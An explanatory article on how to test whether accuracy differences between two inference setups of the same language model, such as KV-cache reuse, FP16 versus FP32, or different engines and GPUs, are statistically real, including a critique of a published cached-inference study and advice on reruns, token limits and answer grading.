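# Testing whether an accuracy gap between two inference configurations of one model is real

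## Why two ways of running the same model can score differently

A large language model consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Engineers can run this procedure on different chips, with different software, in different number formats, and with or without shortcuts that avoid repeated work. Each way of computing the output from the same weights is an execution path. Many paths are equivalent in theory, but their benchmark scores often differ by a fraction of a point to a few points. The accuracy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two paths' shares of correct answers on the same questions.

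Gaps can be much larger on small benchmarks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with no randomness in the choice of words. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

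### From weights to a score

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or running at temperature zero. Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so in principle the same prompt always leads to the same answer.

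A benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. A grading program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and accuracy is the share it marks right.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits plus an exponent. FP16, a 16-bit format in wide use for running models, keeps eleven binary digits. That suffices for every whole number up to 2048, but between 2048 and 4096 only the even numbers exist in FP16. The hardware therefore has to round 2049, and by the standard rule for midway cases it rounds to 2048. Adding the same three numbers in two orders then gives two answers:

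(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

BF16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps only eight binary digits and shows the same behaviour from 256 upwards. FP32 keeps 24 and gets 2050 both ways, but it also fails above about 16.8 million. Higher precision reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals when added in shuffled orders, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

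Running a model consists largely of very long sums of this kind. GPU kernels, the small programs that perform each operation on the chip, split these sums up for speed, and how they split them depends on the shape of the data and on the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how the standard libraries choose among many kernels based on the chip and matrix shape, and how the multiplication units in successive NVIDIA generations round differently internally, in ways NVIDIA does not document.

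Researchers disagree about whether the order is also random. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, meaning which of many parallel workers happens to finish first. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for language models, because finishing order almost never matters in the operations a model uses to generate text. Its post shows one matrix multiplication giving bit-for-bit the same result a thousand times. On this account, the order is fixed by the conditions of the run, and it varies because those conditions vary, above all how many other requests the server is handling. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) supports this view with an experiment on two inference engines. When requests were sent one at a time with no reuse of earlier work, a repeat run reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities exactly.

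### What separates one path from another

The key-value cache is the best-known shortcut. To predict the next token, a model combines information from every earlier token, in the form of vectors called keys and values. The cache stores these vectors so that the software computes only the newest token's at each step, instead of recomputing them all. Many servers also reuse them across requests that begin with the same text. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they group the sums differently. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 positions. If 80 positions are cached and 48 are new, and the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 positions fill exactly four blocks.

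Batching means processing several users' requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request lands in batches of different sizes, and that kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the size of their input.

Quantization stores weights or intermediate results in fewer bits, typically eight or four. This changes both the numbers and the order in which they are added, so a quantized model computes a slightly different function. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) distinguish "theoretically lossless" changes from lossy ones, but note that 16-bit rounding makes the distinction less clear.

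The inference engine is the software that does all of this. Engines such as vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers implement the same model with different kernels and defaults, so changing the engine usually changes several of these things at once.

### Why a tiny change rarely matters, and then does

Almost all of these numerical differences leave the output unchanged, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If that token has a probability of 90 percent, a change in the third decimal place does not affect the choice. A token changes only where the two most probable candidates are nearly tied.

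Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which two configurations chose different words. In one run, the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent. Under the other configuration, "have" was at 46.65 percent and "know" at 46.64 percent, so the answer continued with "have" instead. The logit lead of "know" had shrunk from about 0.125 to about zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single logit rounding the other way would be enough to explain the change.

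*Same Request, Different Answer* compared a 7-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights run with and without reuse of cached work, and found that tokens changed less often as the most probable token's lead over the runner-up grew. When the lead was between 0.03 and 0.1 logits, which makes the top token at most about a tenth more probable than the runner-up, 14 of 33 tokens changed. When it was between 0.3 and 1, 20 of 246 changed. When it was above 3, which makes the top token at least twenty times as probable, none of 8,038 changed.

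Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, and nothing makes them converge again. Thinking Machines asked a large model 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, to tell it about Richard Feynman. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 distinct texts. Longer answers have more tokens at which runs can diverge, which is one reason why reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working, show the widest spread in Yuan and colleagues' data.

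### Divergence, flips and gaps

The Feynman answers differ in wording but agree on the facts, so a grader would probably mark them alike. Output divergence means that two paths produce different text for the same prompt, which does not always change the grade. A flip is a question that one path answers correctly and the other incorrectly; statisticians call it a discordant pair. An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy over the whole benchmark that remains after flips in opposite directions cancel.

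Let N be the number of questions, b the number that only the baseline path gets right, and c the number that only the other path gets right. The flip rate is (b + c)/N. The accuracy gap is (c − b)/N, which is positive when the other path scores higher, so the gap cannot exceed the flip rate. If the grader always gives identical texts identical marks, the flip rate cannot exceed the rate of divergence either.

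The rates of text divergence and answer flips can be much larger than the accuracy gap. In one comparison in *Same Request, Different Answer*, the same four-bit model answered 500 grade-school mathematics problems twice, once recomputing everything and once reusing cached work. The text diverged on 45.4 percent of the problems, but correctness flipped on only 12, or 2.4 percent. Three problems were right only with recomputing (b = 3) and nine only with caching (c = 9), so the scores were 453 and 459, a gap of 1.2 points. Most of the differences in text did not change whether the answer was correct, and flips in opposite directions partly cancelled in the scores.

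### Two meanings of "systematic"

Calling an accuracy gap "systematic" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the differences are reproducible, so if you run both paths again, the same differences appear on the same questions. It can also mean that there is directional bias, where one path is more often right on the kind of question sampled, so the differences favour it in the long run.

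Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, use "systematic" in two senses. They call the divergence between cached and uncached computation systematic because it is "deterministic and reproducible", and they call its direction systematic because the cached path scored higher in most of their comparisons. Reproducibility is not evidence of a consistent direction. Rounding that is identical on every run produces the same flips, but those flips can still favor each path equally often, because the rounding of a sum has no connection with which answer is correct.

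In the 500-problem comparison, each path reproduced its own output on every problem when run twice, so the 12 flips between the paths are systematic in the sense that they are repeatable. But pooling them with four similar comparisons gives 20 flips, 13 favoring the cached path and 7 against it, a split that chance could easily produce. *Same Request, Different Answer* therefore reports instability but no detectable bias.

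Flips can also favor one direction without the flip rate showing it. Kübler and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 with several quantized versions on about 25,000 questions. An 8-bit version flipped 8.71 percent of the questions and scored 0.04 points above the baseline. A version that kept the original weights but moved the cache and the attention computation to 8 bits flipped 9.03 percent and scored 0.79 points below. The first version's flips nearly cancelled out, but the second's lowered accuracy more often than they raised it, by far more than chance would readily explain.

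### What a significance test can tell

To judge whether a gap is more than chance would explain, we first define chance with a null hypothesis, a claim of no effect that the data may contradict. The useful null hypothesis here is that the two paths are equally often right on questions of this kind, which means that a flip between right and wrong is as likely to go one way as the other. A null hypothesis that the paths behave identically would be useless, because a single differing token refutes it.

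The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the 12 flips above, the null hypothesis makes each flip a toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses split 9 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 0.146, or about one time in seven. Chance produces such a split often enough that the 1.2-point gap remains unproven. Because the p-value is calculated assuming the paths are equally good, it is not the probability that they are, and it doesn't account for how plausible that was to begin with.

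Analysts usually fix a threshold in advance, by convention 5 percent, and call a result significant if its p-value falls below it. When the null hypothesis is true, a correct test raises a false alarm, or type I error, at most 5 percent of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of flips. If one path wins each flip with probability 75 percent, a test on 12 flips, which requires a split of at least 10 to 2 for significance, finds the bias only about 39 percent of the time. With 40 flips, the power is about 90 percent. A result that is not significant may therefore reflect either two equivalent paths or a small benchmark.

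### What is random when nothing is random

One could object that chance seems to play no role when both paths are deterministic, because running them again gives the same scores, 453 and 459, and so the same gap of six answers.

The choice of questions introduces chance into a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of similar ones. The score is then an estimate of the model's score on that population, and another draw would have given another estimate. Kübler and colleagues also treat the questions as random in their test, with the model as a fixed function.

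Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each would give the same answers every time. If a model has an even chance of being right on a question drawn from the population, its number of correct answers varies between sets of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two could easily be due to which questions were drawn. Wang calls this data noise. Prediction noise arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, and the two variances add. Greedy decoding on a fully controlled path removes prediction noise but not data noise. On a busy server, changing batches can bring some prediction noise back even at temperature zero, and Kübler and colleagues found flips between two runs of an identical command.

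Whether data noise matters depends on which accuracy is being compared. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If both configurations are deterministic, comparing their benchmark accuracies requires only counting correct answers, not a significance test. Wang thinks this comparison is seldom the one of interest, except when the question set is itself the target, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Someone deciding whether to turn on a cache for real users cares about questions that nobody has asked yet, so they need the test.

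Treating benchmark questions as a random draw from a population is a simplification, because people write and select them, often by hand, and no list of the population exists. A significant gap on grade-school arithmetic is evidence that the same two configurations would also differ on other grade-school arithmetic questions. It is weak evidence about legal questions, or about the same cache setting on another chip, which may add numbers in a different order and so change the outcome of different near-ties between tokens.

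## A published case: cached inference scored higher in eight of nine conditions

In April 2026, Chodavarapu and Xu of Kent State University reported that three language models usually answered more arithmetic questions correctly with the key-value cache on than with it off. They concluded that cached inference in FP16 differs from uncached inference in a consistent direction. Engineers turn the cache on for speed and expect it to change nothing else. If Chodavarapu and Xu are right, a setting that almost every server uses also affects how often a model is correct. The accuracy comparison comes from the first of the paper's five experiments. The other four examine how the divergence arises, spreads through the model and changes tokens.

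### Two paths, three models, three decoding strategies

The uncached path recomputes attention over the whole text for every new token, while the cached path reuses stored keys and values. Both paths load the same weights in FP16 through Hugging Face Transformers and run on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own generation loop instead of calling the library's standard function so they could record the logits of the whole vocabulary and give both paths the same random seed at every step.

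Chodavarapu and Xu tested LLaMA-2-7B from Meta, Mistral-7B-v0.3 from Mistral AI and Gemma-2-2B from Google, which they chose partly because their attention mechanisms differ. Attention uses many parallel heads, each of which uses a query to look up information in the earlier text. In some designs, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each set serves one query head in LLaMA-2, two in Gemma and four in Mistral. Chodavarapu and Xu expect more sharing to amplify the divergence, because a rounding error in a shared key affects every head that uses it.

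Three models each ran with greedy decoding, top-k sampling and top-p sampling, making nine conditions. Top-k sampling draws at random from the 50 most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. Both used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most probable tokens before the draw. The paths share a seed, so they would draw the same token whenever they assigned identical probabilities, and any difference in the text must begin with a difference in the probabilities.

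The questions come from GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school math word problems with single-number answers. Chodavarapu and Xu drew 700 of its 1,319 test questions at random and ran each one under five seeds. They count each combination of question and seed as one pair of runs, one cached and one uncached, which gives 3,500 pairs per condition and 31,500 in all. The loop stopped any answer that reached 128 tokens, or about 100 English words.

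For greedy decoding, they switched on deterministic settings that they say ensure bit-for-bit identical reruns on the same GPU. They report no self-rerun, in which the same path answers the same questions twice, to confirm this. Lorup (2026) compares study designs in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* and lists this control as missing from theirs. *Same Request, Different Answer*, which found divergence but no detectable bias, also mentions the missing control as one difference between the two studies.

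### The scores

The two paths produced different text in all 31,500 pairs. The cached path scored higher in every condition except Gemma with greedy decoding. The gaps below are differences between the published, rounded percentages.

| Model | Decoding | Correct with cache | Correct without cache | Gap (points) | Significant after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Greedy | 3.3% | 2.0% | +1.3 | yes |
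| LLaMA-2-7B | Top-k | 3.3% | 1.2% | +2.1 | yes |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Top-p | 2.8% | 1.7% | +1.1 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Greedy | 6.6% | 2.0% | +4.6 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Top-k | 6.5% | 1.7% | +4.8 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Top-p | 5.0% | 1.9% | +3.1 | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | Greedy | 1.9% | 2.1% | −0.2 | no (p = 0.43) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-k | 3.9% | 1.1% | +2.8 | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-p | 3.3% | 1.3% | +2.0 | yes |

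Without the cache, all three models score between 1.1 and 2.1 percent. With it, they score between 1.9 and 6.6 percent. Mistral gains the most, answering correctly more than three times as often under greedy decoding. The counts are small; a score of 1.1 percent is about 39 correct answers in 3,500 runs. The cached and uncached scores never add up to more than 8.6 percent, so in every condition both paths were wrong on at least 91 percent of the pairs.

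Chodavarapu and Xu also measured how far apart the two paths' next-token probabilities were, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The average ranged from 10.68 to 12.83 across the nine conditions, and they remark that "these are not small numerical perturbations". Values this high mean that tokens that are likely on one path are almost impossible on the other. But once two runs have written different words, they are continuing different texts, so their probabilities would differ greatly even without further rounding error. The averages therefore show that the runs diverged, but they are a poor measure of the size of the original numerical difference.

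### The tests

They tested the accuracy gaps with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It takes the questions that only one configuration answered correctly and compares their split between the two configurations with tosses of a fair coin. Pairing controls for difficulty because both configurations answer the same questions.

Running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value falls below 5 percent by chance, so Chodavarapu and Xu applied two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.0056 if the nine conditions are the full set of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. Eight conditions pass even the Bonferroni correction.

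The paper does not state how many tests the correction covers. There may be more than nine, because the paper also compares decoding strategies with one another. It reports power of at least 0.97 for 16 comparisons and sets aside two others as underpowered: greedy against top-p for LLaMA-2, and top-k against top-p for Gemma. It also mentions bootstrap confidence intervals for the accuracy gaps, which are computed by redrawing the data many times to see how much a result varies, but the results table gives such intervals only for KL divergence. The table also omits the flip counts b and c, so a reader cannot recompute the p-values from the published scores.

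### From the scores to "systematic"

Chodavarapu and Xu first rule out sampling as the cause of the divergence. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, yet the two paths produced different text in every greedy pair.

They then test whether the differences favour one path. If the numerical differences acted like random noise, they would turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. In eight of nine conditions the cached path scored higher, and the difference was significant under McNemar's test even after the correction. They infer that the direction of the divergence is "systematic rather than random". They interpret the exception to mean that greedy decoding gives neither path a reliable advantage in Gemma.

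To identify the cause, they repeated the comparison in FP32 on 600 questions per model, and the two paths produced the same token every time. They conclude that FP16 rounding is the "sole causal driver". They explain that the cached path adds numbers in a different order, which introduces errors into the stored keys and values that every later token depends on.

The paper therefore advises operators who reuse cached work in FP16 to expect outputs that differ systematically from recomputed ones, in a direction that depends on the model's architecture. It recommends FP32 for anyone who needs the two paths to agree, describing it as expensive but the only current fix.

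Chodavarapu and Xu treat the universal divergence between the two paths as their main behavioural finding and call the accuracy gap an "indicator" of bias between them. But the 100 percent divergence rate only counts how often the texts differ, so it can't show which path is more accurate. Only the accuracy table supports the claim that the cache favours correct answers.

### Low scores and cut-off answers

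Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that the scores are low and give two reasons. The 128-token limit may cut off some answers before the model reaches a result, and the model may imitate the worked examples in the prompt instead of solving the question. They therefore ask readers to treat the gap as evidence about the two paths, not as a measure of how well the models reason. They add that their main findings do not depend on the level of accuracy.

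The scores in the table are low compared with other evaluations of these models. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reported 14.6 percent on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter model, more than four times the best LLaMA-2 score in the table. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) puts Gemma-2-2B at 25.0 percent. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported 52.2 percent for an earlier version of Mistral, though it used the most common of eight answers to each question, which usually raises the score.

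A short token limit can account for a shortfall of this size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and changed only the maximum answer length. With 128 tokens, the model scored 4.85 percent, and the limit cut off 99.1 percent of its answers. It scored 51.55 percent with 256 tokens and 93.18 percent with 1,024, where the limit cut off 0.2 percent of answers. Qwen3-8B may write longer solutions than the three older models, particularly when their prompt includes worked examples to copy, so Verma's result doesn't establish how much the 128-token limit lowered scores in Chodavarapu and Xu's runs.

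McNemar's test is still valid when scores are low, because it uses only the flips, but low scores affect what a flip means. If the 128-token limit cuts off most answers, an answer counts as correct only if the model reaches it within that limit. A path that happened to write slightly shorter solutions would then score higher without being better at arithmetic. The results table has no truncation rates for the two paths, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

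The study covers three models and one benchmark, which Chodavarapu and Xu list as a limitation. They expect divergence in any system that uses the cache in FP16, because it follows from how floating-point addition works, but they have no comparable reason to expect cached inference to score higher elsewhere. They suggest that future work test models trained to follow instructions and allow longer answers.

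### What a reader has to settle

The conclusion depends on the answers to three questions:

- What counts as one observation? Chodavarapu and Xu count 3,500 pairs per condition, but these come from 700 questions that each model answered five times, and under greedy decoding a new seed gives the model nothing to randomise.
- Are nine conditions nine pieces of evidence? Each model contributes three of them with the same weights, and all nine use the same 700 questions.
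- Is rounding the cause of the accuracy gap? The FP32 runs stopped after 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the main runs, and the published results from them cover divergence but not accuracy. Chodavarapu and Xu also offer no mechanism by which rounding errors would favour correct answers. Could some other difference between the cached and uncached generation loops have produced the gap?

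## Setting up a comparison that can be tested

Chodavarapu and Xu's result left open whether their two generation loops differed in something besides the cache. No significance test can settle that, because a test measures only how unevenly the flips split, not what caused the split. A sound comparison requires changing only one setting, giving both paths the same questions, saving the result for every question, running each path twice, and checking on the server that the setting took effect.

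### Change one setting

It is hard to change the inference engine without changing other settings too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines, with Transformers as the reference. They used FP16 weights, greedy decoding, one H100 GPU, one request at a time and the same limit on answer length throughout. They also applied the chat template themselves, because an engine may otherwise add its own version of this markup, which shows where the user's message begins and ends. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model still scored 78.47 percent on GSM8K in Transformers and 61.87 percent in Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points.

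Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to numerical drift and partly to engine defaults that a user could correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama. That suggests a default is responsible, since there is no obvious reason for rounding to make answers consistently shorter. To measure how an engine's arithmetic affects accuracy, the experimenter first has to find such defaults and match them across engines.

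A cache setting is easier to isolate, but doing so still takes care. *Same Request, Different Answer* kept the weights, their number format, the engine build, the decoding settings, the request order and the hardware the same within each comparison. Requests went out one at a time, so none shared a batch. The cache stayed in 16-bit numbers even when the weights had four bits, so changing the weight format did not also change the cache's precision. After the work moved to another machine with a newer GPU driver, rerunning two earlier passes over 80 tasks reproduced every token of both.

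### Use the same questions and keep every result

Both configurations need the same questions, with the same prompt text, in the same order. The order matters because a server can carry cached work from one request into the next. The rule for choosing questions should not depend on the results. *Same Request, Different Answer* used the first 500 test questions of GSM8K and the first 80 tasks of a benchmark where the model must call software tools over several turns.

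The benchmark should also be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. The models in that study solved about nine in ten GSM8K problems, which left room for flips in both directions. Their success rates on the tool-use tasks were between 1.2 and 18.8 percent, and the study drew no conclusion about accuracy from those tasks because so few could flip. Chodavarapu and Xu's scores are near the bottom of that range.

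Totals are not enough for a test. Take the scores of 453 and 459 out of 500 from the comparison of recomputed and cached answers. The same two totals could come from three very different sets of results:

| Right only on the baseline path (b) | Right only on the other path (c) | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 41 | 47 | 0.59 |

The middle row shows what happened. We can distinguish the three rows only with per-question results, which many evaluation programs do not save by default. The LM Evaluation Harness, a common open-source program for running benchmarks, saves them with the option `--log_samples`, which Kübler and colleagues call crucial in the instructions for their testing code. They also say to average a question's scores before testing if it runs several times on one path, so that each question enters the test once.

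It helps to save more than the grade. With the full text, the experimenter can grade again without rerunning the model. The token count and stop reason help identify cut-off answers, and the token IDs show differences that disappear when tokens are converted back into text.

### Run each path twice

Kübler and colleagues used vLLM to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs, with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They then reran the identical command and made three changes that in theory should not affect the answers.

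| Change from the baseline run | b | c | Flip rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| vLLM to Transformers | 339 | 359 | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| Eight GPUs to one | 302 | 305 | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| H100 to A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | +0.14 |

The two counts for Transformers follow from its published flip rate and accuracy gap. None of the four splits is uneven enough to be statistically significant, so these changes flipped hundreds of individual grades without a detectable effect on accuracy.

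Of the rerun's 331 flips, 328 were on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a set of hard competition problems, and the other three were on a test of instruction-following. The remaining four benchmarks had none. Long worked solutions and changing batches could both contribute, but Kübler and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Going from eight GPUs to one flipped 338 MATH questions, but rerunning the same configuration flipped 328. Without the rerun, an experimenter would have attributed all 338 flips to the GPU count. On the other five benchmarks, going to one GPU flipped 269 questions and the rerun flipped three, so there the GPU count did alter the answers. In the A100 row, both the chip and the number of GPUs changed on MATH, because a vLLM bug forced Kübler and colleagues to run that benchmark on a single A100.

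When the same configuration is rerun, some answers flip between right and wrong. These flips go both ways about equally often, so they don't invalidate a test of the accuracy gap. They do make a real bias harder to detect, and they make it impossible to tell which individual flips the setting caused. Attributing changes to the setting is much easier when reruns are nearly identical. Verma switched between two software libraries for computing attention, and the text changed on 55.1 percent of 256 GSM8K prompts. Repeat runs with the same library differed on only 0.86 percent, so nearly all of the divergence came from the switch.

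Reruns can also expose a setting that the experimenter did not know about. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, repeating a run with cache reuse on changed the model's course of action in 31 of 80 tool-use tasks. The cause was a second cache in the llama.cpp engine. This cache is on by default and keeps whole past conversations in main memory. With it off, one of the 80 tasks changed. vLLM has no such second cache, but its ordinary cache persists between runs if the server keeps running. Two runs on one server differed on 7 to 22 of 80 tasks, while runs that each began on a fresh server did not differ. An experimenter should therefore restart the server before each run, or reset its cache and verify the reset.

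Chodavarapu and Xu may already have the data for a self-rerun, because comparing their five greedy runs per question would show whether each path reproduces its own results.

### Four passes per question

In the GSM8K part of *Same Request, Different Answer*, the server answered each question four times in a fixed order, twice recomputing the whole prompt and twice reusing cached work. A difference between the recomputed and cached answers counted as an effect of the cache only if the two recomputed answers matched each other and the two cached answers matched each other. Both pairs matched for every question in every configuration, at 16-bit precision and below.

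A further control restored an empty cache before each recomputed pass, because the cached path starts from whatever the server processed earlier, and two runs might match by luck. It covered 100 questions in four weight formats, with three server sessions per format and a different question order in each session. The engine's counts confirmed that all 2,400 recomputed requests used no cached tokens and all 2,400 cached requests used at least 68. Each path again reproduced its own text on every question, but the two paths gave different text on 2 of 100 questions with 16-bit weights and on 43 to 60 with quantized weights.

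Lorup applied a stricter version of the same idea to 200 GPQA questions. Each question had two copies of the cache the model built while generating, and two caches recomputed from the same tokens in one pass. The main comparison went ahead only if the two caches in each pair matched on all 200 questions, in contents, logits and text. A trial of eight questions had to pass the same check first.

On a shared server, the same path may give different outputs on repeated runs, however careful the setup. It is then better to run every question several times on each path and average the results, as Kübler and colleagues advise for runs with random sampling. Dropping the questions whose outputs varied would change the kind of question under test, because those are the questions with near-ties, where the setting is also most likely to matter.

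### Check that the setting took effect

A server may not act on a command-line option, and the best evidence that it did is a count that the engine reports for each answer. llama.cpp reports how many prompt tokens came from the cache, and *Same Request, Different Answer* used these counts to verify its control runs. The counts showed that the engine's command for erasing the cache left it intact despite returning a success message. The study switched to an option that forces recomputation for a single request, and the counts confirmed that it worked.

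vLLM posed the opposite problem. Version 0.11.0 left the cached-token field in its responses empty even while the cache was working. The engine's log settled the matter. It recorded the cache as enabled at startup, with a hit rate that rose from 87.1 to 99.1 percent over 226 readings. Anyone relying on the responses alone would have concluded that the cache was off and thrown away valid runs.

An empty field may only mean that the server was not set to report the count. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the option that adds these details, `--enable-prompt-tokens-details`, as off by default. Turning it on may not help. In *(Possible bug) --enable-prompt-tokens-details not working?* (2026), a post on vLLM's forum, a user reported that a June 2026 build still returned an empty field with the option on. The log is therefore worth saving with the results. For settings that produce no count,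 such as precision, the startup log is often the only record of what the engine loaded.

### Token limits that cut answers off

Faulty grading can also create a gap between two equally good paths or hide a real one. The token limit is the simplest case. In Verma's runs, raising it from 128 to 1,024 tokens lifted one model's GSM8K score from 4.85 to 93.18 percent. A limit as tight as 128 tokens can favour the path that writes shorter answers. It can also hide a gap, because both paths get most questions wrong, leaving few on which their results can differ.

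In Verma's comparison of two attention libraries, the libraries scored 53.1 and 54.7 percent when answers were limited to 256 tokens. They scored 90.2 and 92.6 percent on the same 256 questions when the limit was 512 tokens. The scores at the lower limit mostly measure which answers fit within it.

Verma recommends choosing a limit by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no answers reach it and the score stops improving. For that model, the score levelled off at about 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit from there to 4,096 changed 7 of 1,319 final answers and corrected none. Most answers ended well before the limit, so the average length grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

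Reasoning models need a much higher token limit. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used all of them on reasoning, never reached a final answer and scored 8.4 percent. Unfinished answers still lower scores in recent evaluations. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) recomputed its scores from finished answers only. Across its three groups of configurations, sorted by hardware memory, the median gain ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 points with reasoning on and from 0.6 to 2.2 points with it off.

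That recalculation gives a useful upper estimate for a single model but is risky for a paired comparison. Each path may leave different questions unfinished, and those are probably harder than average, so the two paths could be scored on questions of different difficulty. It is safer to raise the limit until the share of unfinished answers is negligible, then count the remaining ones as wrong and report their share for each path.

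### Answer extractors that misread correct answers

A grading program first has to find the final answer in the model's text. Verma saved one set of 1,319 GSM8K answers and graded the identical text with three extraction rules:

| Extraction rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign near the end | 54.59% |

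The marker rule missed correct answers that appeared elsewhere in the text. The phrase rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The 35.78-point spread comes entirely from the grader and is more than seven times the largest gap that Chodavarapu and Xu reported.

A strict extractor can distort the comparison even when both paths use it. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the initial grader accepted only the answer format specified in the prompt. It marked between 13 and 37 percent of the recomputed responses wrong for their format alone, which reversed the ranking of the quantized versions by accuracy and inflated the number of flips about fourfold. If one path ends with the requested format and the other states the same number in a sentence, a strict grader records a flip although both answers are right. A rounding difference that changes the wording can therefore look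 like a change in accuracy.

Because the study had saved every response, it could correct the grades without running the models again, and it published both the original and corrected grades. The new grader compared answers as numbers, so 18 and 18.0 counted as equal.

A faulty extractor can also hide a gap, because two configurations will score almost the same if the grader marks nearly every answer wrong. Kübler and colleagues left MATH out of their tests of a 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing mismatch gave even the baseline a score close to zero.

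Before the main run, it helps to check the extractor by hand on a sample of answers that it marked right, marked wrong and could not parse. After the run, someone should read both solutions for each flip, ideally without knowing which path produced which. The 500-question comparison has 12 flips, so this means reading 24 short solutions.

### What to write down before the first run

The first thing to record is the configuration. Verma advises doing this before the model starts, because a record pieced together afterwards can omit the condition that changed the score. The record should identify the exact version of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the chat template, the question set, the engine, the GPU driver and the extractor. It should also give the precision of the weights and of the cache, the batch policy, the cache's starting state, the token limit and the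 rules for ending an answer.

Four decisions about the analysis belong in the same document. For a comparison of cached and uncached inference on three models, they might read as follows:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Accuracy gap on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with greedy decoding and the named extractor |
| Family of comparisons | One test per model, three in all |
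| Equivalence margin | Gaps smaller than one point count as unimportant |
| Stopping rule | Run every question on every model and test once, at the end |

The main outcome needs to be chosen before the results are seen, because a single study can measure text divergence, flip rate, accuracy and the distance between probabilities, on many subsets of questions. Researchers who choose afterwards are likely to pick the most striking result, which may be due to chance. Lorup fixed the analysis plan before the main precision experiment. The main outcomes were the rates at which text, answers and grades disagreed, and McNemar's test was secondary. Under the plan, no question could be excluded.

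The family of comparisons determines how strict each test must be. *Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), a study of methods that discard part of the cache to save memory, named eight quantities in advance. It divided the usual 5 percent risk of error by eight and reported a 99.375 percent interval for each quantity. Readers can check that arithmetic, but they can't check Chodavarapu and Xu's correction.

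The equivalence margin also has to be chosen before the results are known, because after seeing a gap of 0.8 points, anyone can find a reason to call one point unimportant.

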